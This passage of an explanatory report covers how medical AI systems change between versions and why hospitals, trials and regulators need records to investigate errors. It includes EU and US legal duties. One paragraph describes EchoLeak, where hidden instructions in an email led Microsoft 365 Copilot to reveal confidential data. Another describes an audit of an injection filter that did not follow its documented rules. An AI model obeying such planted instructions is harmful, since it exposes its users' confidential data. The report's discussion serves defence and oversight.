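| Doctor's question | Whether the doctor mentioned the patient's kidneys |
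| Assistant's answer | Whether the warning was missing |
| Copy of K1 | Whether the old index prevents the error |
| Copy of P1 | Whether most of the errors remain with the old prompt |
| Notice of the provider's change | That the default changed at all |
| Ledger entry for K2 | Who added the sheet, why, and how they tested it |

Some of these gaps can make a wrong explanation look convincing. Without K1, the investigator has only two results, 18 errors with P2 and 17 with P1. The error seems to occur at about the same rate whatever the hospital changes, so the investigator would naturally suspect the weights, W1. The hospital might then replace W1, keep K2, and see the error again.

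If nobody saved the assistant's answer, an investigator could easily conclude that the doctor overlooked a warning. The doctor remembers no warning, but when the investigator asks the assistant the same question, the warning appears about four times in five.

An unrecorded change can also make a common error look like a rare accident. Suppose that, a week later, an engineer raises the limit from three passages to four for an unrelated reason, and nobody recorded the earlier state. The investigator can test only the current system, which leaves out the warning in one of every 100 answers. The system the patient's doctor used left it out in 18 of every 100.

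### What reports on medical devices contain

Published evidence suggests that investigators often lack basic facts about real incidents. Babic and colleagues examined 943 adverse-event reports about AI devices, filed between 2010 and 2023, in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. They measured how often four details were missing and compared the results with reports on medical devices in general.

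| Missing detail | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

An outside investigator couldn't complete even the first step of the method for nearly a third of the AI reports. These figures may not represent AI devices in general, because fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Babic and colleagues did not measure how many reports named the software version or its settings.

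Other evidence suggests that versions are hard to trace. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates, and note that records don't fully link updates to later safety events. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, found similar problems in regulators' databases in Europe, Australia and the United States. Only some of the databases link a device's records to its versions, and regulators typically keep approvals, adverse events and recalls in separate places. A regulator might know that a device was updated in May and failed in June, but not which version failed.

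The reports also show how hard it is for outsiders to check who was at fault. In 2019, a patient received a reassuring result from HeartFlow's heart analysis, then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The report classed the event as an injury, but HeartFlow's investigation concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and the software had worked properly. Several reports on DarioHealth's blood glucose meter blamed users, including one who had used expired test strips. In another, the company wrote that the user had refused to help with troubleshooting and that it lacked enough information to investigate.

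These explanations may all be correct, but outsiders have to take most of them on trust, and a manufacturer has an interest in finding that its software was not at fault. Babic and colleagues suggest having independent investigators examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files the report.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that each incident report should include the product's name and version, and a description of the inputs, the output and what the user did next. This would be a large improvement for a device whose software changes only when its version number does. But a report on the hospital's assistant could list W1 correctly and still omit K2, the component that caused the error.

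### What investigators of AI agents would need

Ezell and colleagues ask for much more detail. Their proposal covers AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks. It distinguishes what every incident report should include from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and the system | Change logs |
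| Temperature, random seed and similar settings | Full inputs and outputs of every component |
| Versions of the tools and what they can do | What each tool returned, and its state before and after use |
| Logs with sensitive details removed | Complete logs, including the model's written reasoning |

For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues also want companies to give investigators secure access to the same model version in the same runtime environment, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Together these records would support most of the method described above. But they ask for a change log with each new model version. Although the log would cover changes to other parts of the system, a company that took this literally might not record a new index until it next changed its model.

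Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to illustrate why investigators need logs and records of changes. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could get Copilot to reveal confidential data by sending an email containing hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's defences had not stopped the instructions, but not why. Copilot might have treated them as a genuine request from the user, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but without the logs and a record of what Microsoft changed, outsiders can't judge how well the fix addressed the cause.

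Public collections of AI incidents rarely fill such gaps, because they depend on news stories and voluntary submissions. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents to regulators, who could ask for more information.

### A filter that did not follow its documented rule

Even a detailed description of a system can be wrong about what the system did. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited CASCADE, a filter they had developed to stop attacks like EchoLeak. It gives each text a risk score, then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. According to its documentation, CASCADE blocks any text that scores at least 0.49.

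They ran 5,000 test texts through a fixed version of the code and examined every decision. In the version without a language model reviewer, the documented rule blocked 24 texts, all among the first 48. The test set contained many duplicates, and 12 malicious texts that the filter blocked early in the run were only referred to a person when they appeared again.

The cause was a component that adjusted the thresholds. By default, it used different values for the first 50 requests, and this was not documented. A separate check, meant for model output, was running by mistake on the first 100 characters of each input. It blocked another 27 texts, 23 of them harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

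It was also unclear which threshold the filter had used for referring a text to a person. The code contained four possible values, and the deployment files set it to 0.42. However, the software moves some scores to exactly 0.05 below the threshold and others to exactly 0.02 below it, and the recorded scores clustered at 0.31 and 0.34, which suggests the threshold was actually 0.36. Nobody could work out the later blocking threshold this way, because the software had not logged the thresholds it applied or the final score it compared with them.

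This is a single research system, but the audit shows a problem for replay. A hospital could record the exact code and settings of such a filter, start a fresh copy, and send it 100 replays. The copy would process about half of them using its early thresholds, which the live filter had stopped using long before the incident. The hospital would need to save the filter's internal counters as part of the system's state, or at least send the copy 50 other requests first. Its event records should also include the score and threshold behind each decision.

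### When the model is no longer available

Replay also requires the old model, and providers retire models quickly. Sarkar ran the tests of prompt structure on a commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When Sarkar checked on 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the 15 models named in the study. Those ten included four of the eight in the main comparison, so nobody can now repeat the study as designed on that service.

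Sarkar could still recheck much of the analysis because the study had saved 293 of the models' raw outputs. An investigator can check saved outputs for errors, but cannot use them to find out what the old model would have produced with a different index or prompt. If the provider had retired W1 before the hospital investigated, the hospital would still know that the warning was missing on Friday, but it could no longer run the 100 replays with K1.

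Retiring a model can leave the cause of an earlier failure unknown. An earlier version of Sarkar's study reported that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu were structurally inaccessible, after requests to them kept failing. Sarkar later noticed that the study's own software abandoned any request after 60 seconds and logged it as a connection failure. Many models that reason at length before answering can take longer than that. The time limit is now the main suspected cause, and Sarkar has withdrawn the finding, but the models have been retired and the cause remains unknown.

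The eight models in the main comparison were open, so a researcher could in principle download the weights and run them elsewhere. Different serving software might change the results, as Pape and colleagues found with mathematics problems. A hospital that relies on a provider's closed model can't download the weights. It should run its replays as soon as it learns of an incident, and check when the provider will retire the model before postponing an investigation.

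## Comparing outcomes when the system has changed

Replays can explain one wrong answer, but a hospital also needs to know whether its assistant is good for patients overall. It compares how patients fare with and without the assistant, usually over several months. If someone changes the index, the prompt or the model during that time, the result is an average over several systems and may not be true of any of them.

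### One name, several treatments

The same problem arises in surgery. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, consider a hospital with three surgeons. The effect of surgery on a patient is the difference between the outcome the patient would have with surgery and the outcome without it. If the surgeons differ in skill, the outcome with surgery depends on who operates, so surgery has no single effect even for one patient.

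Most studies avoid the difficulty by assuming that each treatment has only one version. The statistician Donald Rubin made this part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption". For an AI tool, it can be written as

Y(1, k) = Y(1, k′)

where Y(1, k) is what would happen to a patient whose doctor uses version k of the tool, and k and k′ are any two versions. For the hospital's assistant, every new manifest is a new k. If versions do differ in their effects, researchers are "effectively comparing different treatments under the same label", according to *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2026). Randomising patients doesn't solve this. It makes the two groups of patients similar, but it doesn't make the versions similar.

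The assumption can hold for one outcome and fail for another. Carey's *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates* describes a test in which Bukhari and colleagues ran two versions of an FDA-cleared program on the same 110 CT scans. The program looks for stents and measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease. Version 1.4 found eight of ten stents, while version 1.3 found none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score was 452.7 with version 1.3 and 288.5 with version 1.4, and radiologists preferred the older version in 58.2% of cases. A hospital that installed the update without recording the date could later mistake a drop in its yearly average score for an improvement in its patients' arteries.

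A study that ignores versions still measures something definite. VanderWeele and Hernan define an overall effect in which each patient gets whichever version they would get in practice, and show that researchers can estimate it without knowing who got which. The average outcome with the tool is then

E[Y(1)] = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …

where p₁ is the share of patients who get version 1, m₁ is their average outcome, and so on. The weights depend on how long each version happened to be in use and how busy the hospital was at the time.

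### Two hospitals with the same error rate

In an invented example, two hospitals each check 9,000 answers from their AI assistants. Hospital A's assistant changed after the first 6,000, and nobody recorded the change.

| | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, before the change | 6,000 | 240 | 4% |
| Hospital A, after the change | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |
| Hospital A, total | 9,000 | 540 | 6% |
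| Hospital B, total | 9,000 | 540 | 6% |

The totals are identical, but hospital A's assistant now makes errors more than twice as often as it used to. If neither system changes again, the next 9,000 answers will include about 900 errors at hospital A and 540 at hospital B. Hospital A's 6% also depends on when the change came. If it had come after 3,000 answers instead of 6,000, the same two versions of the assistant would have given an overall error rate of 8%.

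Averaging can even hide a change from benefit to harm. Suppose staff who work without the assistant make errors 8% of the time throughout. Hospital A's assistant then lowers the error rate by four percentage points before the change and raises it by two afterwards. The overall effect is

(2/3 × −4) + (1/3 × 2) = −2

so a study of all 9,000 answers would report that the assistant prevents errors, when the version now in use causes them.

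Hospital A could discover the rise by plotting its weekly errors, since a jump from 4% to 10% in samples this large is not due to chance. But the plot wouldn't show the cause. A new kind of patient, a new laboratory kit like the one at Clalit, or the weather could produce a similar jump. In the New York pilot, Noori and colleagues found that the share of patients who missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points during heat waves, storms and floods. The model also became worse at predicting who would miss one, although its version had not changed. If an update had gone live in a stormy week, people could easily have blamed it for the worse predictions.

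### When staff training starts on the same day

Suppose that hospital A also began a course on using the assistant on the day the system changed. Let c be the effect of the system change on the error rate, in percentage points, and t the effect of the course. If the two effects simply add up, then

4 + c + t = 10, so c + t = 6

One equation can't determine two unknowns. Each row of this table fits the data perfectly.

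| Effect of the system change | Effect of the course | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | 0 | Undo the change |
| +9 | −3 | Undo the change and keep the course |
| 0 | +6 | Keep the change and stop the course |

The last row is plausible because a course could encourage staff to ask the assistant harder questions. Collecting more answers wouldn't help, because every answer comes from either the old system with untrained staff or the new system with trained staff.

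With a ledger entry, the hospital would at least know that there are two possible causes. If it has also kept the old system and the staff's questions, it can run the old system on the questions staff asked after the course. If the old system gets 1% of them wrong, the course lowered the error rate by three percentage points and the system change raised it by nine. The course may have helped because staff now mention kidney function when they ask about a dose.

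A replay can measure errors in the answers but not what happens to patients, because it can't show what trained staff would have done with the old system's answers. To separate the effect of the course from that of the system change, the hospital has to start them on different days or train only some of the staff at first.

### An AI tool that changed during a study in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, changed its AI tool and supported its staff at nearly the same time. The tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. At each clinic, Penda gave the tool to a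 randomly chosen half of the clinicians.

In February, Penda revised the prompts and the thresholds for warnings, partly to stop the tool from asking for tests that its clinics couldn't do. It also rewrote code after responses became slow, bringing the average response time below three seconds. From 1 March, it began coaching clinicians, recognising those who used the tool well, and privately telling each clinician how they compared with colleagues.

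The tool's effect was larger in the second period, and Korom and colleagues attribute much of this to the support for staff. They have some evidence for this. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left the problems behind red warnings unresolved only slightly less often than clinicians without it, even though Penda's reviewers found the warnings generally sound. But the clinicians coached in March also had a faster tool with better prompts than clinicians had in early February. The exact dates of the February changes would help separate the effect of coaching from the effect of the improved tool. If Penda finished most of its changes by mid-February, the second half of the month shows how clinicians used the improved tool without coaching.

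The design otherwise handled the changes well. Korom and colleagues separated the two periods, with about 16,000 visits in the first and 23,600 in the second. The clinicians without the tool worked in the same clinics during the same weeks, so a malaria outbreak, for instance, would have affected both groups. Penda also ran the tool in "shadow mode" for these clinicians, where it checked their notes and logged its signals but never displayed them.

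Shadow mode can show whether a trend comes from the tool or from the people using it. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that initially produced a red signal fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes behind the warnings. A more lenient threshold could also cause this fall, but it would reduce the hidden red signals for clinicians without the tool as well.

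Doctors reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A separate trial of the tool began on 22 April, four days after this study ended, so the versions from February did not affect its results. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics over 12 weeks (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95%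 confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two studies' results are more likely to differ because they measured different things than because the tool got worse. The first study's main result was about clinicians' decisions, and the second's was about patients' health. Expert reviewers in the trial also rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, and that difference was not significant either.

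ReachMD calls the tool in the trial AI Consult 2.0, and Michigan Public (2026) gives the model as GPT-4o. These names are not enough to rule out a change in the tool, because neither identifies the prompts, the thresholds or the dated snapshot of the model.

### A useful change that splits the data in Bern

One change in the Bern intensive care pilot was probably an improvement, but it also made the results harder to interpret. Doctors had noticed that the system often raised alarms just after a patient arrived. Noori and colleagues found in the logs that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors are already watching the patient closely. These early alarms were about as frequent for patients who later developed organ failure as for those who remained stable. The team therefore stopped sending doctors alarms from that hour.

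The pilot is part of a randomised trial in which sections of the intensive care unit switch between working with and without the alarms. The trial is meant to test whether the alarms reduce deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure. A copy of its registry entry, BiotechHunter's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON*, gives a target of 1,962 participants and a schedule running from August 2025 to May 2027 for the main results. If the trial has kept to this schedule, the new rule took effect partway through, and the trial is now testing two treatments, because some patients' doctors received alarms from admission and others' only from the second hour.

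Some outcomes will change for trivial reasons. The rule should reduce the number of alarms that reach doctors by about a sixth, even if the model and the patients stay the same. Someone who counted alarms per patient without knowing about the rule might think the patients had become less ill.

The trial's design makes the effect on deaths easier to untangle, because doctors work without alarms in some sections both before and after the new rule. Researchers who know the date of the rule can estimate the effect of the alarms separately for each period, but each estimate will be less precise. Suppose the rule divides the trial into equal halves, and the estimate from the whole trial has a standard error of s. Each half then gives an estimate with a standard error of √2 × s, and the difference between the halves has a standard error of

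√(2s² + 2s²) = 2s

The trial would need four times as many patients to measure the effect of the new rule as precisely as the effect of the alarms overall. A trial just large enough to show that the alarms save lives would therefore be unlikely to show whether withholding the early ones saved more. The hospital had good reasons to make the change without waiting for that proof.

### What reports of trials leave out

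Readers can take a change like Bern's into account only if the trial's report mentions it. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for reports of AI trials, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, applied the checklist to 74 reports of medical trials, nearly all involving language models. Only 17 reports (23.0%) covered this item fully.

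The scoring was strict. Ko and colleagues divided the item into questions, and a report had to answer every one that applied:

- Which version did the researchers use?
- Was it the same version as in earlier studies that supported the trial?
- Did the version change during the trial, and if so, how and why?
- Does the product have a regulatory reference, such as a device identifier?

A report that gave the exact version but didn't mention whether it had changed would count as only partly complete. The 77% figure is therefore not the share of reports that left out the model's name, and only two reports failed to identify even the model family. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that nobody else has validated their questions. The strictness still makes sense for interpreting a trial's result, because readers can't tell whether the result is an average over several versions unless the report rules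 out a change during the trial.

Better compliance with the checklist might not help much. The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI did no better on this item than the rest. Ko and colleagues argue that the item is inadequate because it covers only a single algorithm. They add that even a precise version label cannot identify a system that combines a model with a local document collection and a set of instructions. Of the 74 reports, 32 described customised systems, a category that includes retrieval and further training. Only 20 reports gave the system prompt, which is not on the CONSORT-AI checklist.

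CONSORT-AI doesn't list sampling settings among the details to report either. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers gave GPT-4o the same four emergency cases hundreds of times at different temperatures. When the cases included findings from a physical examination, the model's leading diagnosis was correct 100% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 89.4% of the time at 1. The average number of different diagnoses across the repeated runs rose from 4.5 to about 26. The same model could therefore perform quite differently in two trials that used different temperatures.

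Ko and colleagues want reports to include the base model and any auxiliary components, the version and date of use, how researchers accessed the model, the system prompt and the sampling settings. This would identify most off-the-shelf chatbots fairly well, but it might not be enough for the hospital's assistant because the list doesn't explicitly mention the documents. Researchers could name the retrieval software as a component without saying whether it searched K1 or K2.

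### The same test, a year later

Even if a report gives the exact model ID, the system behind it may later behave differently. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this by repeating one experiment in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with a total of 248,400 requests. Language models from five providers read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. There were 216 founders, covering two genders, six origins, three names for each combination of gender and origin, two levels of university prestige and three countries. Each model assessed each founder 25 times, which required 5,400 requests per pitch.

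Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated ID a year later. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical. The table shows how some details about the founder affected the amount invested, in standard deviations. French names are compared with White American names, and each university's country with the United States.

| Detail about the founder | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
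|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| French name | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in Britain | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Facchini measured nine such effects. If nothing had changed, a difference this large across all nine would occur about five times in 1,000. This is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but the evidence for any single effect is weaker because none passed the strictest test. The results from September and October 2026 were much closer to each other, which makes random variation a less likely explanation for the change over the year.

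Facchini distinguishes two ways in which a test result can go out of date. In version drift, the model behind the ID stays the same, but the provider changes how it runs the model, for example by altering filters, default settings or hardware. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the ID or withdraws it. The term "version drift" is slightly confusing, because the model's version doesn't change. Version drift is a change to S, and product drift replaces or removes W. If a hospital knows which one occurred, it can tell whether to test its assistant with a new model or ask the provider about its servers.

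The outputs alone can't show which kind of drift affected GPT-4.1. In 2025 Facchini's software did not save the model name that the provider returns with each response, so a model substitution can't be ruled out. Saving that name, as the software did in 2026, doesn't always explain a change in results. Between September and October, the elite-university effect in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under the same returned name and sampling settings. Facchini repeated the test only once, so can't tell whether the increase was a real change or ordinary variation between runs.

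The main effect stayed in the same direction, with every model favouring founders from elite universities in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In October, Facchini tested six models on six pitches and found clear evidence of the effect in 33 of the 36 combinations. General findings about language models may therefore hold for longer than measurements of any one model. A hospital could reasonably expect next year's model to omit some warnings too, but not necessarily at the same rate.

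A bias can also move to an outcome that nobody is measuring. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave funded founders from elite universities 30,435 euros more than other funded founders, while its 2026 successor gave them only 9,403 euros more. But the gap in funding rates between founders from elite universities and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

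Facchini also compared how much notice companies promise before they retire a model with how much they gave.

| Company | Notice promised for standard models | Notice given for a model in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement announced |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found |
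| Google | None | About 3.5 months |

These promises are in documentation that the companies can edit at any time, and none of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees a stable model. The notice periods are all shorter than a year, so a hospital that plans a year-long trial with a provider's model may have to switch models before the trial ends. The provider may also switch the model without the hospital noticing. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and disclosed the change in its changelog but not in the responses.

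### Testing the service as patients meet it

If AI tools change this often, perhaps trials shouldn't keep them fixed. VanderWeele and Hernan provide the best argument for this. A patient deciding whether to have surgery often can't choose the surgeon, and a health service can't have its best surgeon perform every operation. Both need to know how patients fare on average with the surgeons available. Similarly, patients can't choose which index a hospital's assistant searches, and a hospital that buys an AI service also gets its updates. A trial with a frozen tool would test a version that few patients will encounter. It might also force the hospital to keep a known fault for months, such as the slow responses that Penda fixed in February.

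This argument holds for one important question, which is whether patients did better because the hospital offered the service during the trial. A randomised trial of a changing tool can answer it without a record of versions, as long as the comparison group is treated over the same period.

The comparison with surgeons is weaker when the question is about the future. Most of a hospital's surgeons will still be there next year, so their average remains relevant, but a new software version usually replaces the old one permanently. In the trial at hospital A, the version with a 10% error rate produced a third of the answers, but from now on it will produce all of them. The trial's average across versions therefore doesn't describe what future patients will encounter.

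One could defend such trials by defining the treatment as the whole service, including the team that maintains it. The average is then still informative if the team's future updates are about as good as its past ones. That argument would be fair for a trial that covered 30 updates, but most trials will include too few to predict much about the next one.

| Question | Can a trial of a changing tool answer it? |
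|---|---|
| Did offering the service help patients during the trial? | Yes, even without a record of versions |
| Does the current version help? | Only with a record of versions, and if enough patients received the current one |
| Did a particular change help? | Only if nothing else changed for those patients at the same time, and usually with a much larger trial |
| Would the service help at another hospital? | Only if that hospital would run similar versions in a similar way |

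The last answer is the hardest to check. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* warns that when a treatment has several versions, it can be hard to predict how well a result will carry over to a new setting. Another hospital would at least need to know which versions the trial covered and how long each was in use.

A trial can be realistic and still keep a record of versions if researchers let the tool change as it would in normal use and save the manifest's hash with every answer. The trial then measures the overall effect, and researchers can use the hashes to match patients' results to versions.

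When a hospital controls a change, it can also randomise who gets it. If it wants to replace index K2 with K3, it could give K3 to a random half of its doctors for a month and compare the two groups. Any training course or wave of flu that month would affect both groups about equally, so the difference would show the effect of the new index. The hospital shouldn't do this when the change corrects a dangerous dose, because half the doctors would keep getting the old one.

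## What the law requires, and what limits the keeping of records

A hospital can compare versions of its assistant by saving a manifest's hash with every answer, but the law might not require it to do so. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor US medical device law has a specific rule about replacing a guideline in a retrieval corpus or rewording a prompt. Broader duties would cover many of these changes, although the most relevant European ones don't apply yet. Privacy law, licences, trade secrets and costs can limit a hospital that wants to keep fuller records than the law requires.

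### When the EU's rules take effect

The AI Act's main record-keeping duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as the triage of emergency patients. Others are high-risk because they are medical devices or other regulated products that need a safety assessment by an outside body. Software that a company sells to help doctors choose doses would normally belong to this second group. If a hospital builds such software only for its own patients, the software may not need an outside assessment, and the hospital's assistant might then not be high-risk. What follows assumes that the antibiotic assistant is high-risk.

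In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Logging, documentation and retention for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Reporting and investigating serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

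The date for incidents comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but reporting may not be required from that date. The incident rules apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, is among the postponed rules. This seems to mean that nobody has to report an incident under the Act until at least December 2027, but this is an interpretation.

Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until someone makes "significant changes in their designs", though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union describes the exemption in the law's explanatory notes as lasting only while the design "remains unchanged", which is a stricter test. It is unclear under either wording whether a retrieval corpus is part of a design. A company that relied on the exemption in 2029 might have to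 show what its medical system looked like in August 2028, so a manifest from that date would be useful even though the Act does not specifically require one.

### What logs and documentation must contain

Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for these logs: to help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a "substantial modification", to help the provider monitor the system after release, and to help the deployer monitor its operation.

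The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search for a face in a crowd. Their logs must identify "the reference database against which input data has been checked", according to DATUREX's copy of the article. A database of faces does much the same job as a retrieval corpus, so EU legislators evidently understood that a system's output can depend on what it searches. They did not extend the requirement to other systems, though some guides suggest otherwise. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, for example, lists the biometric items as minimum requirements for every high-risk system.

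For other systems, what to log is open to interpretation. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* connects Article 12 with giving every training and reference dataset a unique identifier. That reading fits the article's purpose, because nobody can identify a substantial modification from a log that omits modifications. On a narrower reading, a log of requests, answers and errors would be enough, even without a record that K2 had replaced K1. Technical standards could settle the question, but only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

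The rules on technical documentation cover changes more directly. A provider has to write this documentation before it releases a high-risk system and then keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must give the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, any changes planned in advance, and "relevant changes" that the provider makes during the system's life. A new prompt or guideline could well be relevant, but the Act doesn't define the word. The requirement covers only the provider's changes, so if a hospital bought the assistant from a company, the hospital's pharmacist could replace K1 without the company having to document it.

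Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, as Standard Intelligence explains. If a patient sues over a dose three years later, the provider should still be able to show which versions it had released, but the log showing which version was used for that dose may be gone. The hospital can prevent this by keeping at least its short entry for each answer as long as the provider keeps the documentation.

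### Does a new guideline make a new system?

Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider has to put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* reproduces the definition, which the 2026 amendments left alone. A change made after release is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

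- The provider had not "foreseen or planned" it in the initial assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it changes the system's intended purpose.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. It gives no example involving documents or prompts.

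A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in the initial one. For example, it could state that pharmacists will replace local guidelines whenever national advice changes, and that each new index must pass a fixed set of dosing questions before release. A new guideline that followed this procedure would not be a substantial modification. Article 43 explicitly protects planned changes in systems that "continue to learn" after release. A pharmacist's edit probably doesn't count as learning, but the general definition excludes planned changes of every kind, so the result should be the same.

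Unplanned changes are harder to classify. Suppose an engineer rewords P1 and drops an instruction to mention kidney function. If warnings about kidneys become much rarer, the assistant may no longer be accurate enough to comply with the Act, and the rewording would be a substantial modification. If the passages in the index still prompt the warning almost every time, it probably wouldn't be. The provider can't tell from the new wording how often the warning will appear, so it has to test the change to find out whether the law requires a new assessment. The infusion sheet looked even more harmless than this rewording, but it pushed the kidney warning out of the search results.

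The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The guidelines would help hospitals most if their examples included an updated corpus and a revised prompt.

Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, including a hospital, becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help the new one by sharing documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. These rules are also among those postponed. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with any company that supplies its model, specifying the "necessary information". The text doesn't mention notice of changes, but a hospital that became a provider could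 reasonably insist on being told about every change to the model behind a model ID.

### Preserving evidence after an incident

After reporting a serious incident, a provider must investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning about the incident, ten days if someone has died, or two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Freshfields quotes a rule that the provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that may affect "any subsequent evaluation of the causes of the incident".

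This duty requires notice but doesn't prohibit changes. Because it concerns investigations, it doesn't clearly cover a routine update that happens to destroy evidence. A hospital that keeps old releases can remove the infusion sheet from its live assistant the same afternoon and still replay K2 on a separate copy. If it overwrites its index instead, removing the sheet to protect the next patient also destroys the evidence.

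For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of incidents that breach laws protecting fundamental rights, as activeMind.legal's *Article 73* shows. A wrong dose would instead come under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own reporting deadlines and a nearly identical rule against altering a device before informing the authorities. That regulation already applies, so companies that sell medical AI in the EU have these duties now, despite the AI Act's delays.

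The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office order a company to keep all the data and documents the office considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers the systems the office supervises directly, mainly those whose makers also developed the underlying model. The office could use it on a model provider's own chatbot, but probably not on a hospital's assistant.

### The United States

In the United States, the first question is whether the software is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

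- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patients' records or guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The antibiotic assistant might qualify for the exemption if it shows doctors the passages behind each answer. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that recommends a single option, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes the exemption more useful for dosing tools, which often recommend one dose.

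If the assistant is exempt, the hospital can replace K1 or rewrite P1 without having to record anything for the FDA. The independent review condition gives little protection against a missing kidney warning, because a doctor can check the three passages on the screen but not the one that ranked fourth.

If the assistant is a device, its manufacturer must keep records of design changes and get the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Once the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. Congress created a legal basis for these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their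 benefits and risks. The statute covers changes to a device in general, so a manufacturer could presumably include updates to a retrieval corpus.

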